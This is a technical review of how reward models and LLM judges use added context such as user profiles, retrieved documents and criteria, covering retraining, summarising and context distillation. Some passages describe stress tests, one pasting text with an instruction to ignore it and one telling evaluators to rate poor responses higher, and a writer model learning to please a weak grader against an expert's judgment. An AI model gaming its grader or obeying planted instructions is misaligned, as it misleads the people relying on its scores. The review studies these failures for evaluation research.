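A scalar reward model trained only on prompts and responses may misread anything else in its input, however short. Ma and colleagues think this mismatch explains why their evaluators became less accurate when the prompt included a user's old posts. Mismatch can severely reduce accuracy, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reward models often make good use of context they weren't trained to read. Retraining with the context can help a great deal, especially when the training pairs can't be judged correctly without it.

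### What unfamiliar context does to a score

Training a reward model on preference pairs adjusts the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. It does not set the overall level of the scores. Pitis and colleagues note that adding a constant to every score would fit the preferences equally well. Training also corrects gaps only on the kinds of input in the training data. If a developer adds a profile to the prompt and the training data had no prompts like that, the model still returns a score, but training never corrected its errors on such input.

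Suppose response A is better than response B, and a filter keeps every response that scores above 2.0:

| Effect of the context | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Probability that A wins | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 | A |
| Both scores fall equally | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 | Neither |
| The gap shrinks | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 | A |
| The gap reverses | 1.9 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.43 | B |

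If extra context shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, a builder can still use a fixed threshold. The builder scores a standard response, such as one from an older model, with the same prompt and context, and applies the threshold to the difference between the two responses' scores.

A smaller gap does not lower pairwise accuracy by itself, since the model still picks A, but it leaves less room for error. If the context also favours B by half a point, the model still picks A when the gap would otherwise be 1.2, but picks B when it would be 0.3. A builder can tell these cases apart by recording both scores with and without the context, but not from accuracy alone.

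### Tests with altered formats

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how reward models react when the format of the input changes but the better response stays the same. They altered pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways and compared accuracy before and after. The ten evaluators, seven scalar reward models and three LLM judges, were among the highest-scoring on RewardBench in December 2024. The table shows the range of effects across all ten for some of the alterations:

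| Alteration | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the responses | +4 points | −2 points |
| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" at the end | +13 | −7 |
| The better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | −3 | −43 |
| The answer formats of two maths solutions swapped | +1 | −23 |
| The prompt written in a simple letter-shifting cipher | −5 | −64 |

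Quotation marks made the input look unfamiliar but did almost no harm, so an unfamiliar appearance alone is not enough to make a reward model perform worse. The gains of 4 and 13 points both came from one model that started at only 71%.

Of these, the pasted response is the most similar to added context. It lowered one model's accuracy from 87% to 44%, which is below chance. The model may have penalised the better response for repeating text that the prompt said to ignore. If so, the cause was distraction more than an unfamiliar format.

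The maths result is a clearer case of mismatch. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always has it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell for nine of the ten evaluators, including a drop from 95% to 73% for one widely used Skywork model. The mathematics had not changed, so these evaluators had partly been scoring the format. The three LLM judges lost 5 to 15 points, so the problem isn't limited to scalar models.

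Raw scores often changed a lot even when the rankings did not. A builder who uses a fixed threshold should therefore recheck it after any change to the prompt's format, even if pairwise accuracy looks the same.

None of these alterations added a profile or a source document. The results show that reward models can be very sensitive to format, but not how much of the harm from added context comes from a mismatch with the evaluator's training.

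### Training a reward model to ignore format

Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy. They had a language model paraphrase each response in the training data, then trained a reward model to give both versions similar scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt, y the original response, ỹ its paraphrase and s the score that human annotators gave. The first term trains the model to match the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the two versions. The weight α was 10. The table compares this model with one trained without the penalty:

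| RewardBench category | Original pairs: standard | Original pairs: with penalty | Altered pairs: standard | Altered pairs: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs in three of the four categories, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Part of that loss may be harmless, because a model that stops relying on clues such as the answer box will score lower on a benchmark that contains them. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, either as the final output or as training data, an LLM judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

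The penalty is useful only when the added context should make no difference. For instance, a builder could penalise changes in the gap between two responses' scores when the prompt includes another user's profile. Applying the same penalty when the prompt includes the correct user's profile would train the model to ignore information it needs.

### Context that helps without special training

Added context can make a reward model more accurate even when the model has had no special training in using it, so unfamiliar input is not always harmful. Pitis and colleagues tested two such models, UltraRM and a Mistral model, on their dataset of preferences that reverse with context. Adding a one-sentence criterion raised accuracy from 52% to 88% for UltraRM and from 51% to 87% for the Mistral model.

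Both models started at about chance on that dataset, so they had little room to get worse. Ordinary benchmarks are a stricter test. Pitis and colleagues added short descriptions of what mattered in each comparison to RewardBench and to two sets of human preferences, HHH and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose in all six cases, by 1.4 to 2.7 points.

Retrieved documents can also help reward models that weren't specially trained to use them. On RAG-RewardBench, a set of 1,485 machine-written items, Coman and colleagues tested four reward models trained on general preference data. All four were more accurate with the documents, and their accuracy range rose from 64–70% to 67–74%.

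A one-sentence criterion probably causes little trouble because it resembles the user instructions that are common in training prompts. Ten old forum posts are less familiar, and it is also hard to infer from them anything about the current request. Either the unfamiliarity or the difficulty of the inference could explain a drop in accuracy.

Some evaluators ignore unfamiliar context instead of being misled by it. In another test by Pitis and colleagues, the prompt asked for bad examples and told the evaluator to rate poor responses higher. An evaluator that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the original labels. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with only 31% of the labels, but Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with 87%, compared with 88% without the instruction.

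### Reward models retrained with profiles

If mismatch were the only reason that profiles do harm, training with profiles should remove the harm. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, using Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A language model wrote a short description of each user from the user's earlier questions. The table shows accuracy on Personalized RewardBench, averaged over its three subject areas:

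| Method | 3B: without profile | 3B: change with profile | 8B: without profile | 8B: change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | −1.9 | 59.2% | +1.9 |
| GPO | 64.0% | +2.1 | 64.3% | +1.0 |
| VPL | 54.9% | +1.4 | 64.2% | +2.4 |
| PAL | 58.6% | −5.9 | 49.9% | +5.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | −2.2 | 60.2% | −0.3 |

When each subject area is counted separately, the profile helped the 8B model in 12 of 15 cases but the 3B model in only 5 of 15. Training with profiles therefore did not reliably make them useful. The most accurate model in the table, the 3B Bradley-Terry model, did better without a profile.

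But this is a weak test of the mismatch explanation. According to the paper's appendix, the "without" versions of the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe models still received some profile-style information about the user, so for these two methods the comparison measures the effect of adding a written description to what the model already had. GPO gives the clearest comparison, because its "without" version saw only the question and the responses. The profile helped GPO in five of six cases, and the average gain across all six was 1.5 points.

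Training may also have left some of the mismatch in place. At least two of the methods, PAL and VPL, kept the language model that processes the profile frozen and trained only smaller components on top of it. The training profiles came from chatbot questions, while the benchmark profiles came from forum posts.

Most of the changes are also small. In 21 of the 30 cases, accuracy moved by less than 3 points, roughly the margin of error on a single score in this benchmark. Profiles tended to help models that were weak without them, which Ma and colleagues attribute to greater room for improvement. Chance variation in training could produce the same pattern, because a model that happens to train badly without a profile is likely to do better when trained again.

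The GPO results fit the idea that training removes some of the harm. They don't show that training teaches a reward model to infer what a user wants, since even the best of these models scored far below the 98% or more that Gemini reached with an explicit list of the user's criteria.

### Pairs that cannot be judged without the context

The training data may matter more than the method. If one response in each pair is usually better whatever the context, a model can learn to pick it and ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues ruled this out by using reversals, pairs in which each response is better in one context and worse in another.

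They fine-tuned the Mistral reward model on about 34,000 examples, including both these reversals and ordinary preference data. The table compares it with the original model:

| Test set | No context: before | No context: after | With context: before | With context: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, one-sentence criteria | 51.0% | 51.1% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversals, descriptions of a situation | 51.0% | 51.1% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
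| Multifaceted Bench (system prompts) | 51.6% | 51.7% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| HHH | 89.1% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 78.1% |

The first two rows favor the new model because its training data came from the same source. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of whether the skill carries over, and accuracy there rose by about 11 points. Accuracy without context barely changed on HHH and Chatbot Arena and rose by 2 points on RewardBench. Including ordinary preference data in training may be one reason, but the experiment did not test this.

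The fine-tuned model also handled profiles better. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it choose the response that each user would prefer. Given the profile, the original reward model agreed with those choices 70.7% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 80.3%. Without a profile, the fine-tuned model agreed only 52.8% of the time. The profiles were written to be informative, so the result doesn't show that the model could use a raw history.

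### Training with retrieved documents

Coman and colleagues turned an existing set of search questions into 4,000 training pairs. Fifteen language models answered the questions from retrieved documents, and another model labelled the answers. In 90% of the pairs, the better response answered the question and agreed with the documents, while the worse one failed to do one or the other. In the remaining 10%, a passage needed for the answer was missing, and the better response declined to answer. Related passages often remained, so the model being trained could not simply learn to decline when the documents were off topic.

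To see whether the documents mattered, they trained the same four base models again without documents in the input. All the models then read documents in the test, ContextualJudgeBench:

| Base model | Trained without documents | Trained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 54.8% | 74.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.9% | 75.2% |

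This is some of the strongest evidence that matching the training input to what the evaluator sees in use can matter a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because when Coman and colleagues trained without documents, they also stopped using agreement with the documents to choose the pairs. About half of the 24B model's gain came from the category in which the documents lack the answer and the better response declines. Accuracy there rose from 11.2% to 81.6%. A model trained without the documents can hardly learn when to prefer a refusal, because that depends on what the documents contain.

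Coman and colleagues also state that these models beat general reward models with 70 billion parameters or more, but that comparison mixes the benchmark's two scales. It is fairer to compare the large judges with the versions they trained to name the better response in text, because both are scored on the same scale. The best of these versions, with 14 billion parameters, scored 53.9%, while the 70-billion-parameter SFRJudge scored 51.4%. The lead is small enough to be due to chance, but the result is still impressive for a much smaller model, given that SFRJudge had trained on 680,000 pairs.

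### Length as a shortcut in legal training data

Training with the right context can still fail if the pairs contain an easier clue. Franzone and colleagues fine-tuned language models to prefer legal answers that the retrieved passages support. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows the accuracy of Ministral-8B on 280 legal pairs after different kinds of training:

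| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| 940 legal pairs | 61.9% |
| 1,600 general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Both sets | 66.0% |
| Legal pairs rewritten to similar lengths | 81.8% |
| Both sets, with the legal pairs rewritten | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped little, probably because the responses differed in length. In pairs of an answer and a refusal, answers averaged about 100 tokens and refusals about 11. The answer was better in 64% of those pairs, so a model could do fairly well by preferring the longer response without reading the passages. Franzone and colleagues removed this clue by rewriting refusals and other responses to similar lengths. They also rewrote the test pairs the same way, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the rewritten style.

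The contrast between good and bad responses was essential. Preference optimisation, which uses both responses, raised accuracy by 35.3 points on the 156 pairs in the final test set, while training the model on the same data to imitate only the better response raised it by 1.9 points.

Some of the improvement carried over from Australian criminal law to US housing law. Before training, Ministral answered "yes" to almost every question about housing statutes, so it was right on all the questions where "yes" was correct and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the others. Two Qwen models improved by less than 3 points on the same questions, so other models may not benefit as much as Ministral did.

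### Side effects of training with context

An evaluator retrained to read documents may also have to judge ordinary requests without any. All the legal results above come from tests that supply passages, so they don't show whether retraining affects accuracy on ordinary requests. For the models that Coman and colleagues trained, the closest evidence is RAG-RewardBench with its documents removed. Their models scored 63% to 69%, and the four general reward models scored 64% to 70%. The training does not seem to have damaged general judgment much, although this is only one benchmark.

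With the documents included, the retrained models did worse, while the general ones improved. Coman and colleagues suspect that the benchmark is at fault, because many of its documents may not help to identify the better response. But the effect was very different in its two halves:

| Average accuracy of the four retrained models | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness items | 60.2% | 64.2% |
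| Harmlessness items | 78.2% | 55.8% |

The training data may explain these results better than irrelevance does, since irrelevant documents should not have helped in one half. Coman and colleagues kept only harmless, factual questions, and in 90% of the pairs the better response was an answer. The models may have learned that when documents are present, a well-supported answer is best, even if the request calls for a refusal. On the general harmlessness items, all four models fell from at least 81% to about chance.

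In that case, training on documents removed one mismatch and created another, between harmless training questions and harmful requests with documents attached. Adding such requests to the training data, with refusals as the better response, might prevent this. A builder should test a retrained evaluator on safety items with documents in the prompt, because these models looked fine when tested without documents.

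## Selecting and summarising context

Many builders can't retrain their evaluator because they use a commercial model and control only its prompt. They can still send less context, or send it in a form that is easier to use. This is worthwhile only if it beats both sending the context unchanged and leaving it out, and some published tests make only one of those comparisons. In the tests so far, judges did about as well with the relevant passages as with a whole document. They also did better when a separate, trained model turned a user's history into criteria or a short profile. Asking the judge itself to process the context before deciding has mostly failed.

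### Only the nearest sentences

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared five ways of giving a judge the same source, using 166 answers from RAGTruth, 33 of them free of errors. The judge also saw the question and the stated requirements each time. For the shortest version, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in the answer, which came to 11% of the text:

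| What the judge received | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 0.927 | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim | 0.908 | 3.73 |
| The source without those sentences | 0.870 | Nearly three times as many as with the whole source |
| The whole source with numbered sentences, and a citation required for each complaint | 0.922 | 2.88 |
| An evidence graph written out as text | 0.979 | 18.39 |

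With only the excerpt, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source. It kept 94% when it received everything except the excerpted sentences, so the 98% is less impressive than it sounds. As in the placebo experiment, some of the extra flags probably fell on real errors.

The false positives are better evidence that these were the right sentences. They nearly tripled when the sentences were missing, but rose by just 11% when the judge had only those sentences. That rise, from 111 to 123 false positives over 33 answers, could easily be noise.

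In this experiment, the excerpt still raised recall by 30 points over leaving the source out, compared with 32 points for the full source.

Selection made the judge cheaper to run, but not more accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested it on HaluEval's summaries of long documents, where the full document had barely helped. They predicted that showing the judge only the five nearest sentences would add at least 5 points to balanced accuracy. It went from 0.692 to 0.680, and the interval for the change runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 4. In another run, a judge with no document scored 0.689 on this task. If length had been the main obstacle, cutting the document should have helped, unless the selection missed the sentences the judge needed.

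This kind of selection also can't reveal what a response leaves out. Suppose a report on a drug trial mentions a serious side effect and a summary omits it. Every claim in the summary may be true and supported by the nearest sentences, but those sentences may not include the one about the side effect. To assess completeness, a judge needs the whole document or a list of points the response had to cover.

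### A citation for each complaint

Numbering the source's sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint lowered false positives from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer on 33 error-free answers, while recall fell by only half a point. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a cut of at least 25% and got 14%, but no other change they tried improved precision with so little loss of recall. The result comes from one run with one judge, and they introduced the numbers and the citations together, so either could be responsible. The requirement may work because a judge that looks for a sentence to cite sometimes finds that the source supports the claim it was going to criticise.

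Citations also make complaints easier to check. A program can reject a sentence number that doesn't exist, and a person can read one sentence instead of the whole source. An invented claim may have no matching sentence, so the instructions should cover that case, for example by letting the judge write "none".

### Sources rewritten before judging

Kumar and colleagues found that having a judge restate a long document before judging lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 on 500 pairs of HaluEval summaries. The interval for the loss runs from 1.3 to 5.7 points. The judge had done slightly better with no document, so the restatement probably did harm. The same step made no detectable difference on question answering.

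Inaccurate restatements don't seem to be the main reason. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gave them a median faithfulness score of 0.90. When the judge restated its rubric at similar length instead, its own score was even lower, at about 0.645, although chance could explain the gap. Writing at length before the verdict may therefore make the judge worse, whatever it writes about.

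Kumar and colleagues also tested this step with a judge that had a HaluEval question and answer but no source. The judge's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.65, perhaps because it reconstructed the facts from memory and then confirmed its own version.

The evidence graph did more damage. It comes from a program that splits an answer into claims and uses a small entailment model to link each claim to source sentences that support or contradict it. The program then applies fixed rules to these links to find errors. The graph works well when used this way. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the program had a recall of 0.927, against 0.915 for the LLM judge, and raised 5.6 false positives per error-free answer, against the judge's 7.5.

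But when Kumar and colleagues wrote the graph out as text for the LLM judge, false positives rose to 5.5 times the number with the ordinary source. The judge produced 18.39 per error-free answer, more than the 12 to 15 from judges given no source in other runs. The program's rules may discount weak links that the judge treated as evidence of errors. If so, the graph swayed the judge towards a verdict much as another grader's opinion can.

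### A planner that writes criteria

Rewriting has worked better for user histories. On Personalized RewardBench, raw posts lowered accuracy, but criteria written by a trained "planner" recovered the loss. The planner, a language model, reads the current question and the user's posts, then lists the points this user probably wants the answer to cover.

Ma and colleagues trained it on about 24,000 questions from LaMP-QA, each with the asker's posts and a labelled list of criteria. Training minimises the usual loss for predicting text:

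loss = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here q is the question, u is the user's posts and aₜ is the t-th token of the labelled list. The loss falls as the planner gives the labelled list a higher probability. The training includes no responses to judge, so it gives the planner no signal about whether its list helps an evaluator.

In use, the evaluator doesn't read the posts:

1. The planner reads the question and the posts, and writes its list of criteria.
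2. The evaluator reads the question, the list and the response. A scalar reward model returns r(q, list, y), and an LLM judge compares two responses in light of the list.

This avoids both suspected causes of the harm from raw posts, the unfamiliar input and the difficult inference.

Evaluators often did better with the planner's list than with no profile. Few other treatments of user history beat leaving the history out. Ma and colleagues averaged these results over several evaluators in each model family.

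However, the result doesn't show that the history helped. The planner also receives the question, and it has learned from thousands of lists what people who ask such questions tend to want, so it might have written nearly the same criteria without the posts. Giving the planner another user's posts would test this, but Ma and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The planner also needs labelled criteria, and few builders have thousands of past requests marked with what each user wanted. Even with such labels, a planner that imitates its training data will probably leave out some criteria, because the lists in that data average about three criteria and those in the benchmark average nearly five.

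### Profiles trained on outcomes

A builder who lacks labelled criteria may still have records of what users did. *RLPF* (2024) trains a model to summarise a user's past activities without needing reference summaries. It rewards the model when a second, frozen language model correctly predicts the user's next activity from the summary. The reward also depends on the summary's length.

*Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a judging task. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The evaluator, called the predictor, predicts whether a given reply will change the poster's mind. These users average 784 earlier posts and comments, so the system retrieves a few, and a "profiler" summarises them based on their relevance to the current post.

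Park and colleagues generated several profiles for each post and measured how accurately a fixed predictor judged the replies when given each one. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the profiler to favour the more useful profiles. The table shows F1 and then AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a reply that changed the user's mind above one that didn't (0.5 is chance).

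| What the predictor saw | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.346 / 0.568 | 0.328 / 0.654 | 0.253 / 0.642 |
| Retrieved posts, not summarised | 0.295 / 0.542 | 0.418 / 0.664 | 0.132 / 0.631 |
| Summaries from three existing methods (range) | 0.257–0.324 / 0.578–0.597 | 0.314–0.414 / 0.635–0.662 | 0.083–0.113 / 0.617–0.632 |
| Trained profile | 0.400 / 0.616 | 0.466 / 0.683 | 0.279 / 0.630 |

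In seven of the nine tests of existing methods, a summary gave a lower F1 than no history. The trained profile gave a higher F1 with all three predictors. AUC also rose for the two Llama models, by about 5 and 3 points, so they were better at telling persuasive replies from unpersuasive ones.

GPT-4o mini's AUC was slightly lower with the trained profile than with no history, so its small gain in F1 probably came from a change in how often it predicted success. The other summaries cut its F1 by more than half but barely changed its AUC, so most of that drop probably had the same cause. A builder who measures only F1 could mistake a shift in the judge's threshold for a change in how well it separates successes from failures.

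Park and colleagues also found that the best profile depends on the predictor, so a builder who changes the judge may have to retrain the profiler. Their task was predicting how one person reacts to another's argument, so the gains may not carry over to judging AI responses.

### Written profiles and retrieved memories

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a written profile with retrieved "memories" of the same user. Each of its 8,298 items contains a question and two responses, and human annotators chose the response that better suited a described person. The benchmark is meant to measure how well models personalise, but the tested models had to choose between the same responses, so they acted as judges. The comparison of profiles and memories covered general chat and reasoning models, but no reward models.

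The models consistently did best with the written profile. With retrieved memories, they mostly did no better than with no information about the user. In one example, a person from Northeast China asked what to eat to recover faster after skiing. The retrieved memories were about a fat-loss diet and didn't mention where the person lived, so the model couldn't take the cold climate or the regional food into account.

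The example also shows why the comparison is not a fair test of form. The memories were mostly posts and reviews that a language model had picked as likely to interest the person, so they might never mention a fact such as a home region, no matter how good the retrieval was. The profile may have done better because it contained more of the relevant facts, and Tao and colleagues had also used parts of it to write some of the responses.

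*Less Is Personal* (2026) points out a further weakness of choosing memories by topic, which is that a record can match the topic of a request and still reveal nothing distinctive about the user. Its method adds one record at a time, values each by what it contributes beyond those already chosen, and stops when no remaining record would help. The method chooses context for a model that writes answers, so its value for evaluators is unknown.

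### Highlights, excerpts and tables of preferences

Even perfect selection can fail. In PersEvalBench, Liu and colleagues knew which turns of each dialogue expressed the user's relevant preferences, because they had planned the dialogues themselves. They marked those turns in the full dialogue, or showed the judge only those turns and the new request:

| What the judge saw | Errors recognised (average of four judges) | False alarm rate (average of five) |
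|---|---|---|
| The new request only | 47% | 22.1% |
| The full dialogue | 56% | 12.4%, on a sample of 50 dialogues |
| The full dialogue with the relevant turns highlighted | 59% | 12.5% |
| The relevant turns and the new request | 57% | 24.0% |

Highlighting helped a little and apparently had no downside. Showing only the relevant turns gave about the same error recognition as showing the full dialogue, but roughly doubled the false alarm rate, making it slightly higher than with no history.

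Liu and colleagues read 50 of these false alarms and traced 78% to the missing dialogue. Some judges flagged a response for borrowing a preference from an unrelated task, because their input left out the part of the conversation that connected the two. Others marked a detail as unsupported when the support was in a turn they hadn't received.

The RAGTruth excerpt probably avoided this problem because Kumar and colleagues selected sentences near every claim in the response that the judge would have to check. Liu and colleagues instead kept the turns that expressed the user's preferences, but a response can also rely on other parts of a conversation, such as an option the assistant offered earlier. A builder who shortens a chat history should therefore keep both the turns that express the user's preferences and any text that supports the response's claims, although these studies didn't test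 that combination.

Liu and colleagues also kept the full dialogue and changed what the judge had to do before its verdict. In one version it first listed the relevant preferences and the evidence for them. In the other it filled in a table that said whether each preference still applied. Each cell shows the share of errors recognised, the false alarm rate and, in brackets, the difference between them:

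| Judge | Verdict straight away | Evidence listed first | Table filled in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5 / 24.6 (41.9) | 71.0 / 29.0 (42.0) | 60.3 / 16.1 (44.2) |
| GLM-5 | 64.3 / 12.2 (52.1) | 65.8 / 16.1 (49.7) | 62.5 / 10.9 (51.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5 / 10.9 (51.6) | 65.0 / 16.4 (48.6) | 54.8 / 11.4 (43.4) |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 / 2.5 (29.5) | 42.4 / 6.0 (36.4) | 18.1 / 1.5 (16.6) |

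Listing evidence made every judge flag more responses, both correct and incorrect, while the table generally made them flag fewer. For Kimi and GLM-5, the difference in brackets hardly changed, so they became stricter or more lenient without getting better at telling good responses from bad ones. The table reduced the difference by 8 points for DeepSeek and 13 for Qwen, because both missed many more errors without a comparable drop in false alarms. Listing evidence first raised Qwen's difference by 7 points, the only clear gain.

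### Who does the difficult part

The treatments that worked each did a task that the judge did badly. When sentences were selected for it, the judge no longer had to search the context, and with the planner or the profiler it no longer had to infer what a user wants. Training on labelled lists or real outcomes had also corrected the planner and the profiler.

When the judge restated a document or filled in a table of preferences, nothing corrected its mistakes. A judge that can't tell whether an old preference still applies will get that table entry wrong, then rely on it for the verdict. In the other two failures, the problem was the material the judge received. Showing only the relevant turns removed details it needed, and the written-out graph replaced the source with doubtful findings.

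This explanation is based on a few studies with different tasks, and several of the results come from single runs. A direct test would compare criteria from a trained planner with criteria the judge generates itself, on the same pairs of responses. If the judge's own criteria worked as well, the form of the list would matter more than the planner's training.

### A history turned into three criteria

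The user who first insisted on fully online courses, in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, shows what a good set of criteria has to do. The user gave two reasons for that rule, unpredictable working hours and being unable to relocate. They now work a regular evening shift, accept hybrid courses, which are taught partly in person, and ask for recommendations with good job placement, a reasonable cost and a timetable that suits them. The history gives a judge three things to check:

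| What the user said earlier | Does it still apply? | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The course must be fully online | No, the user later accepted hybrid courses | Considers hybrid courses as well as online ones |
| They can't relocate | Yes, nothing they said later changes it | Recommends only courses they can take without moving |
| They now work evenings and are free most mornings and early afternoons | Yes, this replaces the unpredictable hours | Favours in-person classes in the morning or early afternoon |

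The faulty response in the benchmark considers only online courses, so it fails the first criterion. A judge given the raw history could easily miss this, because the user called the old rule non-negotiable and mentioned the change almost in passing. A search for messages about online courses could also return the old rule without the update.

The wording of each criterion matters as much as the choice of facts. A criterion such as "Takes the user's schedule into account" would be useless, because the faulty response does that too, citing the unpredictable hours that no longer apply. Each criterion has to state what is true now and what the response should do about it.

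A wrong criterion can be worse than none. If a planner missed the update and wrote "recommends only online courses", a judge without the history would prefer the faulty response and could not detect the mistake. Before relying on such criteria, a builder should have someone check a sample of the lists against the full histories. The builder should then compare how the judge performs with the criteria, with no history, and with placebo criteria, which the planner writes for the same question from another user's history.

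## Context distillation

Context distillation trains an evaluator that doesn't see the context to behave like one that does, so that even a short list of criteria no longer has to be in the prompt for every verdict. It has produced better judges when the context was a set of criteria or an expert's comments. It is a poor fit for a single user's history. If the context makes a judge worse, distillation can't fix the problem when that same judge supplies the training signal.

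### Teacher and student

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave an early general account of the method. The "teacher" and the "student" start as the same language model and differ only in what they read and write:

1. **Collect inputs.** These are ordinary examples of the task, and they need no labels. For a judge, an input is a request with one or two responses.
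2. **Run the teacher.** The developer adds the context, such as detailed instructions, to each input, and the teacher writes its output.
3. **Extract the answer.** A program keeps the part that the student should learn. If it keeps only the verdict, the student learns to reach that verdict without writing out the reasons.
4. **Train the student.** The student learns to produce the extracted part from the input alone.

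In symbols, training minimises:

loss = −E[ log P_student( f(y) | x ) ], with y drawn from P_teacher( · | c, x )

Here x is the input, c is the context, y is the teacher's output and f extracts the answer. In practice, Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, because a single sampled answer omits most of that information.

They tested the method on ten language tasks, scoring answers by how much wording they shared with a reference. Before distillation, the student scored 9.0 without instructions, since nothing in its input specified the task. After distillation it scored 34.7, while the teacher, which was given the instructions every time, scored 43.4. The student gained about three quarters of the instructions' benefit while processing 11 times fewer tokens.

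A student usually can't score higher than its teacher. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong, and the student gained most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher most (a correlation of 0.75). A builder should therefore check that the context makes the teacher more accurate before distilling it.

### Criteria for mathematics, code and safety

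In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter judge. They trained three specialist teachers by reinforcement learning, one each for mathematics, code and safety. They then gave each teacher a short list of criteria for its subject. The mathematics teacher had to solve the problem before comparing the responses, and the code teacher had to trace each program on edge cases. The safety criteria included the warning that "refusing is not automatically safer".

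The student never sees these criteria. It writes a judgment from the request and the two responses, and the teacher for that subject then works out how likely it would have been to write each token at the same point. Training reduces the divergence between the two models, averaged over all the tokens in the judgments:

D = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every possible next token v, where p(v) is the student's probability for v and q(v) is the teacher's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

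Suppose the next token is the verdict. The student gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, while the teacher, having read the criteria, gives them 0.8 and 0.2:

D = 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ −0.173 + 0.277 ≈ 0.105 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to about 0.028 nats. The calculation doesn't depend on which response is better, so if B is the right verdict, the same training step makes the student worse.

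Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct the student's own mistakes. In Snell and colleagues' method, the student learns only from text the teacher wrote.

Across 12 parts of standard benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 65.5% for the untrained model to 79.5% for the finished judge. Only a small part of that gain came from the criteria. When Su and colleagues trained the judge the same way but showed the teachers no criteria, its average accuracy was 1.7 points lower. The criteria helped most on safety and least on mathematics.

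Distilling the criteria did not reduce the number of tokens needed to run the judge. The criteria had a budget of 256 tokens, but the average judgment grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens when the teachers had read them. Longer checking may also explain some of the extra accuracy. The ablation did not test a judge that read the criteria in its prompt, so it doesn't show whether distilling them was better than pasting them in.

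A scalar reward model can learn from a rubric in a similar way, even though it doesn't write a judgment. For *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol condensed a large set of rubrics into 25 criteria in five groups. The reward model learns to predict a score for each group from a language model's internal representations, and its reward is the unweighted average of the five scores. The rubric shapes the training scores but is never included in the prompt.

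### An expert's comments on each response

The context can also differ from one item to the next. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to train models when expert grading is too expensive to use throughout. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. A second copy of Qwen3-8B graded the stories as the proxy reward model, and Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the scarce human expert.

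Training against a weak grader raises the expert's scores at first. After that the writer learns to please the grader in ways that the expert dislikes, and the expert's scores fall. Ye and Benton therefore collected fresh comments from the expert at intervals and used them to update the proxy. The context distillation version works like this:

1. The proxy reads a story together with the expert's comments on it, and writes its own assessment and score.
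2. A filter removes assessments that mention the comments. Otherwise the proxy would learn to cite remarks that it won't have in use.
3. The proxy trains on the remaining assessments, with only the story in its prompt.

They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0% is the writer before training and 100% is a writer trained directly on the expert's scores. The directly trained writer gained 39 points on the expert's scale.

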